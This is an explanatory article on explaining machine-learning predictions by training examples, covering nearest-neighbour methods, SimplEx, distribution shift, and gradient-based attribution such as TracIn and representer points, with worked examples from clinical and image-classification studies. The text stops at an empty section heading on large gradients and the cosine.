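# Explaining predictions by training examples: nearest neighbours, gradient similarity, distribution shift and training provenance

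## What it means to explain a prediction by training examples

A machine-learning model makes predictions from patterns in past cases. An example-based explanation accounts for one prediction by pointing to specific past cases, usually from the model's training data. Researchers also compare new cases with old ones to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data, and to trace a model's output back to its sources.

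*Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a risk calculator built from the records of 10,059 patients in Singapore with diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats. A doctor enters a new patient's age, test results and medicines. The program compares these with the stored records across 69 variables, which three clinicians had weighted by importance, and selects the ten most similar patients. If four of the ten developed a complication within five years, the program estimates the new patient's risk at 40%. The doctor can also open any of the ten records. In a mock consultation with a 40-year-old whose diabetes was badly controlled, the doctor found a similar patient who had started insulin and avoided every complication, and could use that history to recommend insulin.

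Here the ten patients are the whole reason for the answer. The calculation is a count of their outcomes, and anyone can redo it. Fang and colleagues paid for this with some accuracy. Their calculator reached an AUROC of 0.718, against 0.766 for the best conventional model they tried. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random patient who will have a complication above a random patient who will not; 0.5 is guessing.)

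A neural network, by contrast, uses past patients' records during training to set its weights and does not consult them when it makes a prediction. If past patients are listed beside the prediction, someone has computed that list separately, and what it means depends on how they computed it.

Feature-based explanations, the more common kind, score each part of an input, such as age or blood pressure, by how much it mattered to the prediction. Example-based explanations treat the input as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes them as selecting instances from the dataset instead of summarizing features.

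### How training turns examples into a model

A training example usually pairs an input with a label, such as a patient's record with whether the patient later had a complication. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Before training, the parameters and the predictions are more or less random.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance of a complication to a patient who did have one. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Had the model given 25%, the loss would have been about 1.39. The loss gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that most quickly raises the loss on one example, so the training program moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

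θ ← θ − η ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, z for the example, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. In practice each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and the program repeats the step many thousands of times. A language model learns the same way, with the next word or word fragment of a text as the label. By the end of training, many examples have changed the same parameters, so no parameter's value comes from a single example.

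A neural network computes intermediate lists of numbers, layer by layer, between its input and output. The list at a given layer is the input's representation, or embedding. Training shapes the representations so that the last layer can compute the answer from them with a simple calculation, and inputs that call for similar answers tend to have similar representations.

A query is the input or output whose prediction someone wants to explain. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, observe that modern methods commonly connect a query to training examples through either similar representations or a shared influence on the model's parameters.

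### Similarity, cause and origin

Explaining a prediction by training examples can mean finding the examples the model represents most like the query (similarity), the examples whose removal would change the prediction (cause), or the sources the behaviour came from (origin). The results often differ, and a list of examples alone does not show which kind of explanation it is.

Similarity takes the least computation to establish and requires no retraining. The trained model computes representations of the query and of a set of stored examples, and the k examples whose representations are closest to the query's are its nearest neighbours. These examples need not come from the training data. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that lets users choose the comparison examples, so that a doctor can relate a risk model's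 prediction to patients the doctor knows.

The weak point of explaining a prediction by similar training examples is the measure of similarity. A single embedding of a patient combines age, laboratory results, medicines and clinical notes into one such measure. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, gives the example of a 75-year-old on diuretics, for whom the past patients most informative about the risk of kidney injury are not necessarily the most informative about the risk of heart failure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also lists sensitivity to embedding quality among the limits of example-based methods.

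Cause can be defined more precisely as the leave-one-out effect of a training example, which is the change in a prediction when one removes that example and retrains the model. This effect is easy to work out for the Singapore calculator. If one of the ten neighbours is removed, the eleventh takes its place, so a 40% estimate becomes 30%, 40% or 50%. Removing any other patient has no effect, unless that patient had set the minimum or maximum that the program uses to scale a variable. Similarity and cause nearly coincide here because the calculator computes its prediction from the neighbours.

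In a neural network, a training example can be similar to the query without having much influence on its prediction. Suppose the training data contain forty nearly identical patients, all very similar to the query. Removing one changes almost nothing, because the other thirty-nine push the parameters in the same direction. A patient quite unlike the query may still have changed parameters that the query's prediction depends on. Retraining a large model once for every example is impractical, so researchers estimate influence with methods such as influence functions, which use gradients and require no retraining.

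Origin is the loosest of these notions, though it has a precise form in databases. *Why and Where* (2001), a study of tracing database query results, separates "why" provenance, the source data that influenced a result's existence, from "where" provenance, the locations from which the query extracted it. Both kinds of trace are possible because a database query copies values from known places. A neural network doesn't store links from its outputs to its training data, so researchers have to reconstruct its training provenance, meaning the examples, documents or datasets from which its behaviour came.

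Explaining a prediction by training examples is different from finding sources that support it. If a language model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page that was never in the training data can still confirm the figure. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call such a source corroborative, and they call a training source that strongly influenced the output contributive. Training data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour. For memorisation, Worledge and colleagues suggest a criterion that combines the two, requiring a training source that matches the output exactly and was also highly influential in producing it.

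A training sentence that looks like the source of a prediction may not be its cause, as an experiment by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) in *Under the Influence* illustrates. They trained a small language model on the English Wikipedia and tested it on facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then trained another model on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both names of a fact the first model had learned. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was too frequent. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in the text, the first model had learned about 660. The second model failed on 261 of these but still got roughly 400 right. Some relevant sentences surely remained, because the search relied on names and aliases. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that a model may also generally favour common answers or carry over knowledge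 from related facts. In either of these cases, the model may not have needed the sentence that states the fact outright, even though anyone would cite that sentence as the source.

Resemblance is not reliable evidence of origin either, since two works can be alike by coincidence. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents its own attribution method, warns that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment. Finding out who supplied a document, and under what terms, also requires records of data lineage. *Traceprop* (2026) reviews a series of attribution tools and finds none that connects to such records.

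Readers do confuse these questions. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, asked ten oncologists to think aloud while looking at a predicted risk of lung-cancer relapse. The model had learned from a cohort of more than a thousand patients. Beside the score were two or three past patients whom the researchers call "influential examples" and describe as clinically similar, which mixes cause with similarity. Seven of the ten oncologists found the display confusing or misleading. One asked whether the program had compared the patient with the two people on the screen or with a bigger group, and thought that two would be far too few to predict a relapse. That worry would have been justified if the program had worked like the Singapore calculator. Ten doctors at one hospital are a small sample, but people shown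 a few cases beside a score will naturally tend to assume that the score came from those cases.

### When new data differ from the training data

Past cases are a good guide only while new cases resemble them. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. An out-of-distribution input is one drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution, and out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to flag such inputs as they arrive.

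Distribution shifts differ in which part of the data changes. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each label occurs. P(y|x) is the chance of a label given the input, and P(x|y) is the chance of an input given the label.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a car is still "car".

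In a label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, during an influenza epidemic, a far larger share of a clinic's patients have influenza, but the symptoms of the illness don't change. No single patient is unusual, so the shift can be detected only by looking at many patients.

A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training. If a model sorts skin photographs into five diseases and a patient has a sixth, every label the model can give is wrong.

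In a concept shift, the labelling rule P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. When a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, for example, the same reading can get a different label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes this as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a supervised model tries to learn. It is also easy to miss because the inputs look the same as before, so each query still has equally close neighbours, but their labels are out of date.

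Papers use these names inconsistently. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), work in computer vision often uses "concept shift" and "semantic shift" interchangeably, and the survey with the night-time camera example groups label and concept shifts under semantic shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" more narrowly to mean the appearance of new classes, which distinguishes it from label and concept shifts.

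Real distribution shifts can combine several kinds. Crabbé and colleagues trained a network on American patients to predict death from prostate cancer, then applied it to British patients, who were generally older and at earlier clinical stages. They describe this difference as a covariate shift. They then imagined an American and a British doctor, each explaining the model's predictions using 1,000 patients from their own country. For one British patient whom the model had misclassified, the American doctor would be reassured, because the American examples had very similar features and the model had classified them all correctly. The British doctor would have reason to doubt the prediction, because the model had also misclassified the most relevant British example. Similar patients had different outcomes in the two countries, which suggests that P(y|x) differed as well as P(x). The more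 useful examples in this case were the British ones, which were not in the model's training data. The researchers chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such examples would reveal a problem.

### Early history

The interest in similar cases goes back to case-based reasoning, a tradition in artificial intelligence of tackling new problems by relating them to similar past ones, which Aamodt and Plaza described in 1994. Nearest-neighbour classification turns this into a rule by giving a new case the label most common among the k most similar training examples.

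The interest in removing training examples comes from statistics. Cook's deletion diagnostics measure how deleting a data point changes a model's predictions, and *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) names them as a method for finding influential instances. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the influence function to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of how estimates hold up when some of the data are unusual or wrong. Koh and Liang adapted the influence function to deep learning in 2017.

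In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed using the activity of a neural network's hidden units to find a new case's nearest neighbour. *Interpretable by Design* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) revives the idea for language models, replacing the network's own final step with a vote among the neighbours' labels. The resulting explanations are faithful to that vote but, as the paper notes, not necessarily to the original network, whose prediction may differ.

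## Nearest neighbours in a model's representation

To find a query's nearest neighbours, a program first runs every labelled training example through the trained network and stores its representation from one chosen layer. It then runs the query through the network up to the same layer, measures the distance from the query's representation to each stored one, and shows the user the k closest examples with their labels. For a photograph that the network classifies as a cat, the user might see ten training photographs, nine labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog".

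Finding nearest neighbours requires no change to the network, only one pass through the training data and space to store the representations. But the list of neighbours depends on the layer, the distance measure and k, all of which someone has to choose.

### Layer, distance and number of neighbours

A picture's nearest neighbours depend on the layer at which the pictures are compared. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 20 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They then listed the ten training pictures nearest to a test picture of a blue car on a white background, at different layers. In the first three layers, the neighbours shared the car's colours and smooth surfaces but little of its structure. At layers 7,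 9 and 14, they had similar bonnets, headlights and visible tyres. At layers 18 to 20, some neighbours looked quite unlike the test picture, though they still had wheels and the general form of a land vehicle.

Dong and colleagues also take such lists as evidence of which features the network relies on, such as a cat's round face and triangular ears. This inference is weaker than it looks, because ten cats will share many features with an eleventh, whichever of those features the network uses. To find out which ones matter, one would have to alter them in the query and see whether the prediction changes.

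One way to choose a layer is to check how often the nearest neighbour's label matches the network's own prediction. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, did this for 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. On MNIST (handwritten digits), agreement rose from 96.2% at the first layer they tried to 99.8% at the last. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 32.8% to 88.1%, so even at the last layer about one image in eight had a nearest neighbour whose label differed from the network's prediction. Later layers are closer to the prediction, so their neighbours' labels match it more often, but as the blue car shows, those neighbours reveal less about the particular picture.

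The distance measure can reorder the list without any change of layer. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two representations. Cosine similarity compares only their directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For a query at (2, 2) and training examples at (4, 4) and (2, 1), the first example is nearer by cosine similarity (1.00 against 0.95) because it points in exactly the same direction as the query, but the second is nearer by Euclidean distance (1.00 against 2.83).

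Neither measure is the correct one, and both can depend on arbitrary scaling in the representation. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the cosine similarities of learned embeddings can be arbitrary even when their dot products are unique, because training does not fully determine the embeddings. Ordinary classifiers have a similar problem. The last layer multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. If one of those numbers becomes ten times larger for every input and its weights become ten times smaller, every prediction stays the same, but the distances between inputs change. Two networks that agree on every possible input can therefore produce different lists of neighbours. For text, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether an encoder's geometry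 makes cosine similarity reliable.

Representations also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where distances between random points tend to be similar. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between randomly drawn points. In 300 dimensions, no distance was below 20 and most were around 25. When distances are this similar, a little noise is likely to change which point is the nearest neighbour.

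A related problem occurs in the representations of trained networks, where some examples, known as hubs, appear in the neighbour lists of a great many others. *GICDM* (2026) measured this for several image encoders. The least affected case was ImageNet photos encoded with DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels. Even so, the most frequent 1% of images appeared in lists of five neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared in no list at all. Without hubs, the first figure would be slightly above two times and the second below 1%. Before reading much into a listed example, it is therefore worth checking how often it appears for unrelated queries.

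Dong and colleagues found on all three of their datasets that the number of neighbours affects accuracy less than the choice of layer does, and they settled on ten neighbours for CIFAR-10. Showing users fewer neighbours than the program used can mislead them. Suppose six of the ten neighbours are labelled "toxic", but two of the nearest three are labelled "harmless". A user who sees only those three will wonder why the program predicted "toxic". Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority label matches the prediction. This makes the explanation look consistent but hides the disagreement, which may be what the user most needs to know.

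### Neighbours in another model's embedding

Neighbours computed with an encoder that had no part in the prediction describe that encoder rather than the model that made the prediction. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) compares the neighbours that DINOv2 and CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned images, give for the same pictures. DINOv2's neighbours mostly showed a single object from the query, whereas CLIP's often combined several of the query's contents. If someone used either list to explain a third model's prediction, the difference between the lists would come from the two encoders and not from that model.

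*k-NN Jaccard similarity*, covered in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), measures how far two encoders agree on the nearest neighbours of the same query. It divides the number of neighbours they share by the number of different examples in the two lists combined. If two lists of ten share five examples, they contain fifteen different examples between them, so the similarity is 5/15, or about 0.33.

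Embeddings from a separate model are attractive mainly because of scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that retrieves similar training text for each passage it writes. Its training data contain about 11 billion chunks of text. A separate, smaller model had already embedded every chunk as a list of 1,024 numbers while labelling the data with concepts, so the developers reused those embeddings as their index. An exact search of the whole index would be too slow and need too much memory, so they compressed each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64 and searched only a small part of the index each time.

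Steerling's own representations have 4,096 numbers and can't be compared with the index directly. To form a query, the system runs a passage of output through Steerling, averages the representations over the passage, and uses a small network to translate the average into the index's space. It then returns the closest chunks. Madsen and colleagues call the method a scalable proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". They did not try to estimate what would happen without a given chunk, because that calculation is intractable at this size.

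The list may also reflect similarity in the smaller model's embeddings rather than in Steerling's internal representation. The developers trained the translating network to reproduce the embedding that the smaller model gives to the same passage. If it did so perfectly, the search would retrieve exactly the chunks that the smaller model would have found from the text alone, and Steerling's representation would add nothing. Any contribution from Steerling lies in the translation's errors, which may or may not be informative. The only accuracy figure for the search doesn't resolve this, because it measures the effect of compression with no translation involved. In a test with 1,000 chunks from the index, the compressed search returned the chunk among its own ten nearest neighbours 96.8% of the time.

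### SimplEx: the query as a mixture of examples

A plain list of neighbours doesn't show how much each one contributes, or whether together they account for the query at all. The method that Crabbé and colleagues developed, called SimplEx, addresses both points. It starts from the reference examples that the user has chosen, called the corpus. It then looks for the weighted average of the corpus representations that comes closest to the query's representation h:

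ĥ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_C h_C

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. An example with a weight near 1 nearly reproduces the query by itself, and one with a weight near 0 contributes almost nothing.

Suppose that representations have only two numbers and the corpus contains three patients, A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 4). A query at (1, 2) is exactly 25% A, 25% B and 50% C. The weights carry over to the prediction as long as the network's last step is linear, which SimplEx requires. If the network gives the three patients risk scores of 1, 5 and 3, the query's score must be 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3. (For a classifier, these are the scores before the network converts them into probabilities.)

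The mixtures of A, B and C fill the triangle between them. A query at (3, 3) lies outside it. The nearest mixture is (2, 2), half B and half C, at a distance of about 1.41. This distance, ‖h − ĥ‖, is the corpus residual. A large residual means that no mixture of the reference examples is close to the query.

The weights are not always unique. If four patients lie at the corners of a square and the query is at its centre, an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners matches the query exactly, so a doctor could receive two different explanations that fit equally well. A later paper, *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), restricts the mixture to a minimal set of examples surrounding the query and proves that the weights on that set are unique.

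Crabbé and colleagues compared SimplEx with averages of the k nearest neighbours on two tasks: predicting death from prostate cancer with 100 reference patients, and recognising digits with 1,000 reference images. SimplEx reproduced both the representations and the outputs almost perfectly with about five examples. The neighbour averages improved up to a small k, then got worse as larger values of k brought in irrelevant examples. SimplEx has an advantage here because it chooses its weights to minimise the reconstruction error. The comparison still shows that a handful of examples is usually enough, and that using a fixed k is a poor way to choose them.

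SimplEx also scores the features of each reference example, using a quantity that its developers call the integrated Jacobian. The user picks a baseline input x⁰, with representation h⁰, as a point of comparison. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to a reference example x and tracks how much each feature shifts the representation along the way. For feature i the total shift is

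jᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt

where g is the part of the network that computes the representation, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the reference example. Since jᵢ is a list of numbers, the program reduces it to a single score by projecting it onto the query's own shift from the baseline:

pᵢ = ⟨h − h⁰, jᵢ⟩ / ⟨h − h⁰, h − h⁰⟩

The angle brackets stand for a dot product. A positive score for a reference patient's age means that this age shifts the representation the same way as the query's shift, and a negative score means that it shifts the representation the opposite way. If the mixture reproduces the query exactly, the scores, each multiplied by its example's weight, add up to 1 over all features and examples.

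These scores pick out the pixels that matter for the reconstruction. To test them, Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in 500 reference digits and measured how much the residual grew for 100 test digits. When they blacked out only a few pixels, the residual grew more than when they chose the pixels with Integrated Gradients, an established feature-based method. With many pixels, the two methods did equally well.

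The word "explanation" has a limited sense in these methods. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026) uses a related procedure to select examples for a language model's prompt. It picks the example best aligned with the query, then searches again for the best match to the part of the query not yet accounted for. The paper states that "explanation" here means a geometric reconstruction of the query's representation, not a causal account. The same holds for SimplEx, whose corpus may consist entirely of patients the network never trained on.

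A doctor has good reason to be more sceptical of a prediction with a large residual, since the network is extrapolating there. Crabbé and colleagues tested the residual on their American prostate cancer model, using a sample of American patients as the corpus. They mixed 100 further American patients with 100 British ones and sorted all 200 by residual. The British patients tended to have larger residuals, and sorting by the SimplEx residual identified them more reliably than sorting by the errors of the neighbour averages. No method separated the two groups perfectly, because some of the Americans resembled the British patients.

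But the residual is computed without outcomes, so it cannot show whether similar patients fare differently in another country. To check that, the doctor needs reference patients whose outcomes are known. For one misclassified British patient, the American and British reference patients led to the same warning, because the model had also misclassified most of them. For the British patient described earlier, only the British reference patients led to a warning, and the American ones would have been falsely reassuring no matter how small the residual was.

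### Classifiers that decide by their neighbours

In all the methods so far, the network predicts and a separate calculation finds the examples. It is also possible to let the neighbours decide. EBE-DNN, the method for which Dong and colleagues made their neighbour lists, discards the network's own answer and predicts the most common label among the k neighbours. The listed examples then produce the prediction, just as the ten patients do in the Singapore risk calculator. (An earlier method, deep k-nearest neighbours, searches several layers at once, mainly to judge whether a prediction is credible.)

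Predicting from nearest neighbours often loses little accuracy. On MNIST, EBE-DNN beat the original ResNet18 at every layer but the first. On CIFAR-10 it came close to the network at layers 16 and 19, but its accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several wrong classes. Testing only layer 15 would have led to a very different conclusion. Dong and colleagues tried every layer with several values of k, so their best result will slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

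For text, Su and colleagues replaced the final step of three language models with a k-nearest-neighbour vote. The two tasks were recognising toxic statements and natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | Toxic speech: original | Toxic speech: k-NN | Inference: original | Inference: k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
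| BART-large | 80.9% | 81.6% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.8% | 83.7% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.4% | 81.4% | 90.9% | 90.2% |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every case, though the kinds of error shifted somewhat. With DeBERTa, the vote identified 68% of the toxic statements, against 74% for the original model, but a larger share of the statements it flagged were toxic.

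*GraphNNK* (2026) illustrates that such results depend on the representation. It replaces the last layer of a network that classifies graphs, such as molecules, with a weighted combination of neighbours. At one point in training this raised accuracy from 77.9% to 82.7%, but after training finished, the neighbour-based classifier generally did worse than the ordinary layer.

When a classifier predicts from an example's nearest neighbours, its mistakes are easier to trace. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* shows four randomly chosen photographs that its neighbour-based classifier got wrong, each with its five neighbours. All the neighbours looked reasonable, but some of their labels did not, which suggests that the stored labels are a source of error. The neighbours alone don't explain why they were close to the photograph. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) addresses this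 for a classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 9s by the single nearest example. It searches for the smallest change to the image's 784 pixels that would make a 9 the nearest neighbour, which shows which strokes the decision depends on.

A language model can't easily take a vote over billions of passages for every word. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise called PRISM. The model learns a set of prototypes, which are points in its representation space that training keeps close to groups of similar training contexts. To predict a word, PRISM activates a few of the prototypes nearest to its current representation and adds up their contributions to each candidate word's score. A residual supplies whatever the prototypes miss. One prototype, for example, is active after phrases such as "aims to build a sense of" and favours "purpose", "belonging"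 and "ownership". In models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of conventional models of the same size, and sometimes equal or higher.

PRISM's prototypes affect its output. When Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 of the 16,384 prototypes, all associated with sexual vocabulary, the average score for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no loss of text quality. There is weaker evidence that the training passages shown beside a prototype explain the output. PRISM doesn't use them when it predicts, and a search finds them afterwards among the contexts where the prototype is active. Ley and colleagues leave it to future work to retrain the model without such passages and see what changes.

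### Removing the neighbours

When a classifier predicts by a vote among the nearest training examples, one can work out exactly which examples would have to be removed to change a prediction. Su and colleagues did this for their toxic speech and inference tasks, using DeBERTa's representations. They removed the nearest examples that supported the prediction until the vote flipped, then made the removed set as small as they could. They found such a set for every test input. The median size was 211 examples for toxic speech and about 78 for inference, far more than the number of neighbours that vote, because the next nearest example replaces each removed neighbour and usually has the same label.

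These numbers apply only to the vote. Su and colleagues did not change the network's representations, which it had learned from all the examples, including the removed ones. Testing whether the neighbours matter to the network itself requires retraining it without them.

Yadav and Chaudhuri took 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found each image's nearest training images in the network's last layer. For each test image, they deleted the nearest 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 neighbours from the training data and trained a new network from scratch for each of these numbers. The predicted label changed for 0.6% to 1% of the test images on MNIST and 19% to 23% on CIFAR-10.

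Other results from the same experiment count against treating the CIFAR-10 figure as strong evidence that the neighbours mattered. Removing twenty neighbours changed no more labels than removing one. If the neighbours had helped the network to classify the test image, removing them should also have raised its loss on that image. On CIFAR-10 the average loss instead fell for every value of k, and the loss rose for only about 30% of the images. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training images contain enough information to make up for the missing ones. That would explain why k made no difference, but not why a fifth of the labels changed.

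The retraining itself is a more likely cause. Two networks trained on identical data often label some images differently, because training starts from random parameters and uses the examples in a random order. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report retraining the network on the complete data for comparison, so there is no way to tell how many of the labels would have changed anyway. Only changes beyond that number would count as an effect of removing the neighbours.

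## Gradient similarity between training examples and a prediction

Gradient similarity compares examples by how a training step on each one would change the model's parameters. A list of nearest neighbours doesn't account for how each example affected the model during training.

### The effect of one training step

Suppose the training program takes one step on example z, which changes the parameters from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇L(z, θ). If the step is small, the loss on a query q changes by approximately the query's gradient times the change in the parameters:

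L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ) ≈ ∇L(q, θ) · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

A training step on z lowers the loss on q if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step barely changes the loss on q.

Computing the query's gradient requires a label, because the loss compares the model's prediction with an answer. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses the model's own prediction as the label. A high score then means the training example supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

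A logistic regression with two features can be checked by hand. The model gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), and its loss gradient is (p − y)x, the error times the input. The weights w are (0.2, 0.2), and the query is (1, 1) with label 1. The model gives the query a probability of 0.60, so its gradient is (−0.40, −0.40) and its loss is 0.513. The table compares three training points, using a single step with a learning rate of 0.1.

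| Training point | Label | Gradient | Dot product with query's gradient | Cosine | Estimated change in query's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 1 | (−0.40, −0.40) | 0.32 | 1.00 | −0.032 | −0.031 |
| B = (5, 0) | 0 | (3.66, 0) | −1.47 | −0.71 | +0.147 | +0.163 |
| C = (8, 7) | 1 | (−0.38, −0.33) | 0.29 | 1.00 | −0.029 | −0.028 |

The estimates are good for A and C and about 10% too low for B, whose step is much larger. B has by far the greatest effect on the query, because its first feature is large and the model gets its label badly wrong. C is more than twice as far from the query as B, yet a step on C improves the prediction for the query almost as much as a step on A, which is identical to the query.

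### Adding up the steps: TracIn

Training consists of many such steps, so one way to score an example is to add up its effects over the whole run. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a method called TracIn. The ideal version measures the query's loss before and after every step and credits each fall or rise to the example used in that step. If every step used one example, the credits of all examples would add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

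Nobody can do this in practice for a query that arrives after training. Real steps also use batches, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of one example per step unrealistic, since such training would be far too slow. The practical version of TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ)

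Here θᵢ are the parameters and ηᵢ is the learning rate at checkpoint i. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores "proponents" and those with negative scores "opponents".

The formula makes two approximations. First, it uses a straight-line estimate of each step's effect. This worked well in a small network trained on handwritten digits, where the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 for 100 test images. Second, it uses a few checkpoints in place of thousands of steps, which may reduce accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did, because gradients become very small once the loss levels off. Someone who has only the finished model therefore has a less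 informative checkpoint.

TracIn can also score an example that was never in the training data. The score then estimates how training on that example at the checkpoints used would have affected the prediction. A high score is therefore no evidence that the model was trained on the example, and the user needs a separate record of the training data to check whether it was.

To test TracIn, Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, trained a network on the result and ranked the images by self-influence, the TracIn score of an example on itself. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for two other methods. But self-influence is the squared length of the example's gradient, added up over checkpoints. The test therefore shows that mislabelled images have large gradients, which is useful for cleaning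 data, but it is little evidence about whether TracIn ranks the right examples when the query is a different example.

### Similarity of inputs and similarity of errors

The gradient dot product has a simple form in the last layer of a classifier. Let h be an example's representation, p the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The error is e = p − y. Each weight in the last layer connects one number in h to one class, and its gradient is the product of that number and the class's error. Multiplying and adding these products for a training example z and a query q gives

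∇L(z) · ∇L(q) = (e_z · e_q) × (h_z · h_q)

The score is the similarity of the errors times the similarity of the representations. Garima and colleagues show that the same kind of product appears in every fully connected layer, with the layer's input in place of h and the error signal that reaches the layer in place of e.

Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, calculate the error term for a model that is equally confident about both examples and spreads the remaining probability evenly. With ten classes and 91% confidence in the correct label, each wrong class gets 1%. The error term is then 0.009 if the two examples share a label and −0.001 if they do not. At 99.1% confidence, both values are a hundred times smaller.

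A training example that the model fits well therefore scores near zero, however much it looks like the query. Suppose training in the logistic example continues until the weights reach (3, 3). A is still identical to the query, but the model now gives both the correct label with 99.8% confidence, and their dot product falls from 0.32 to about 0.00001. Earlier training on A may well have led the model to the correct label, but A's score at the final parameters is close to zero because another step on A would change almost nothing.

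An earlier method, representer points, uses a related product to break down the prediction itself. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared last-layer weights to the training loss. When training reaches a point where the gradient for those weights is zero, the penalty exactly balances the pull of the n training examples. The weights must then be a sum of the training representations, and the query's class scores, before conversion into probabilities, are

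scores(q) = Σᵢ αᵢ (hᵢ · h_q), where αᵢ = −eᵢ / (2λn)

Each training example's contribution to a class's score is its own error, with the sign reversed and rescaled, times its similarity to the query. Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise the score excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory. When a model misclassified an antelope as a deer, they found that many of the most inhibitory images showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal. This suggested a fault in the dataset that a list of similar antelopes would not have revealed.

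The breakdown is exact only if the last layer has converged very precisely, which rarely happens in ordinary training. Yeh and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer to imitate the original network's outputs. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the new and original outputs was almost 1. Garima and colleagues object that the explanation may still be unfaithful to the original model, and that it leaves out an example's effect on the earlier layers.

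### Large gradients and the cosine

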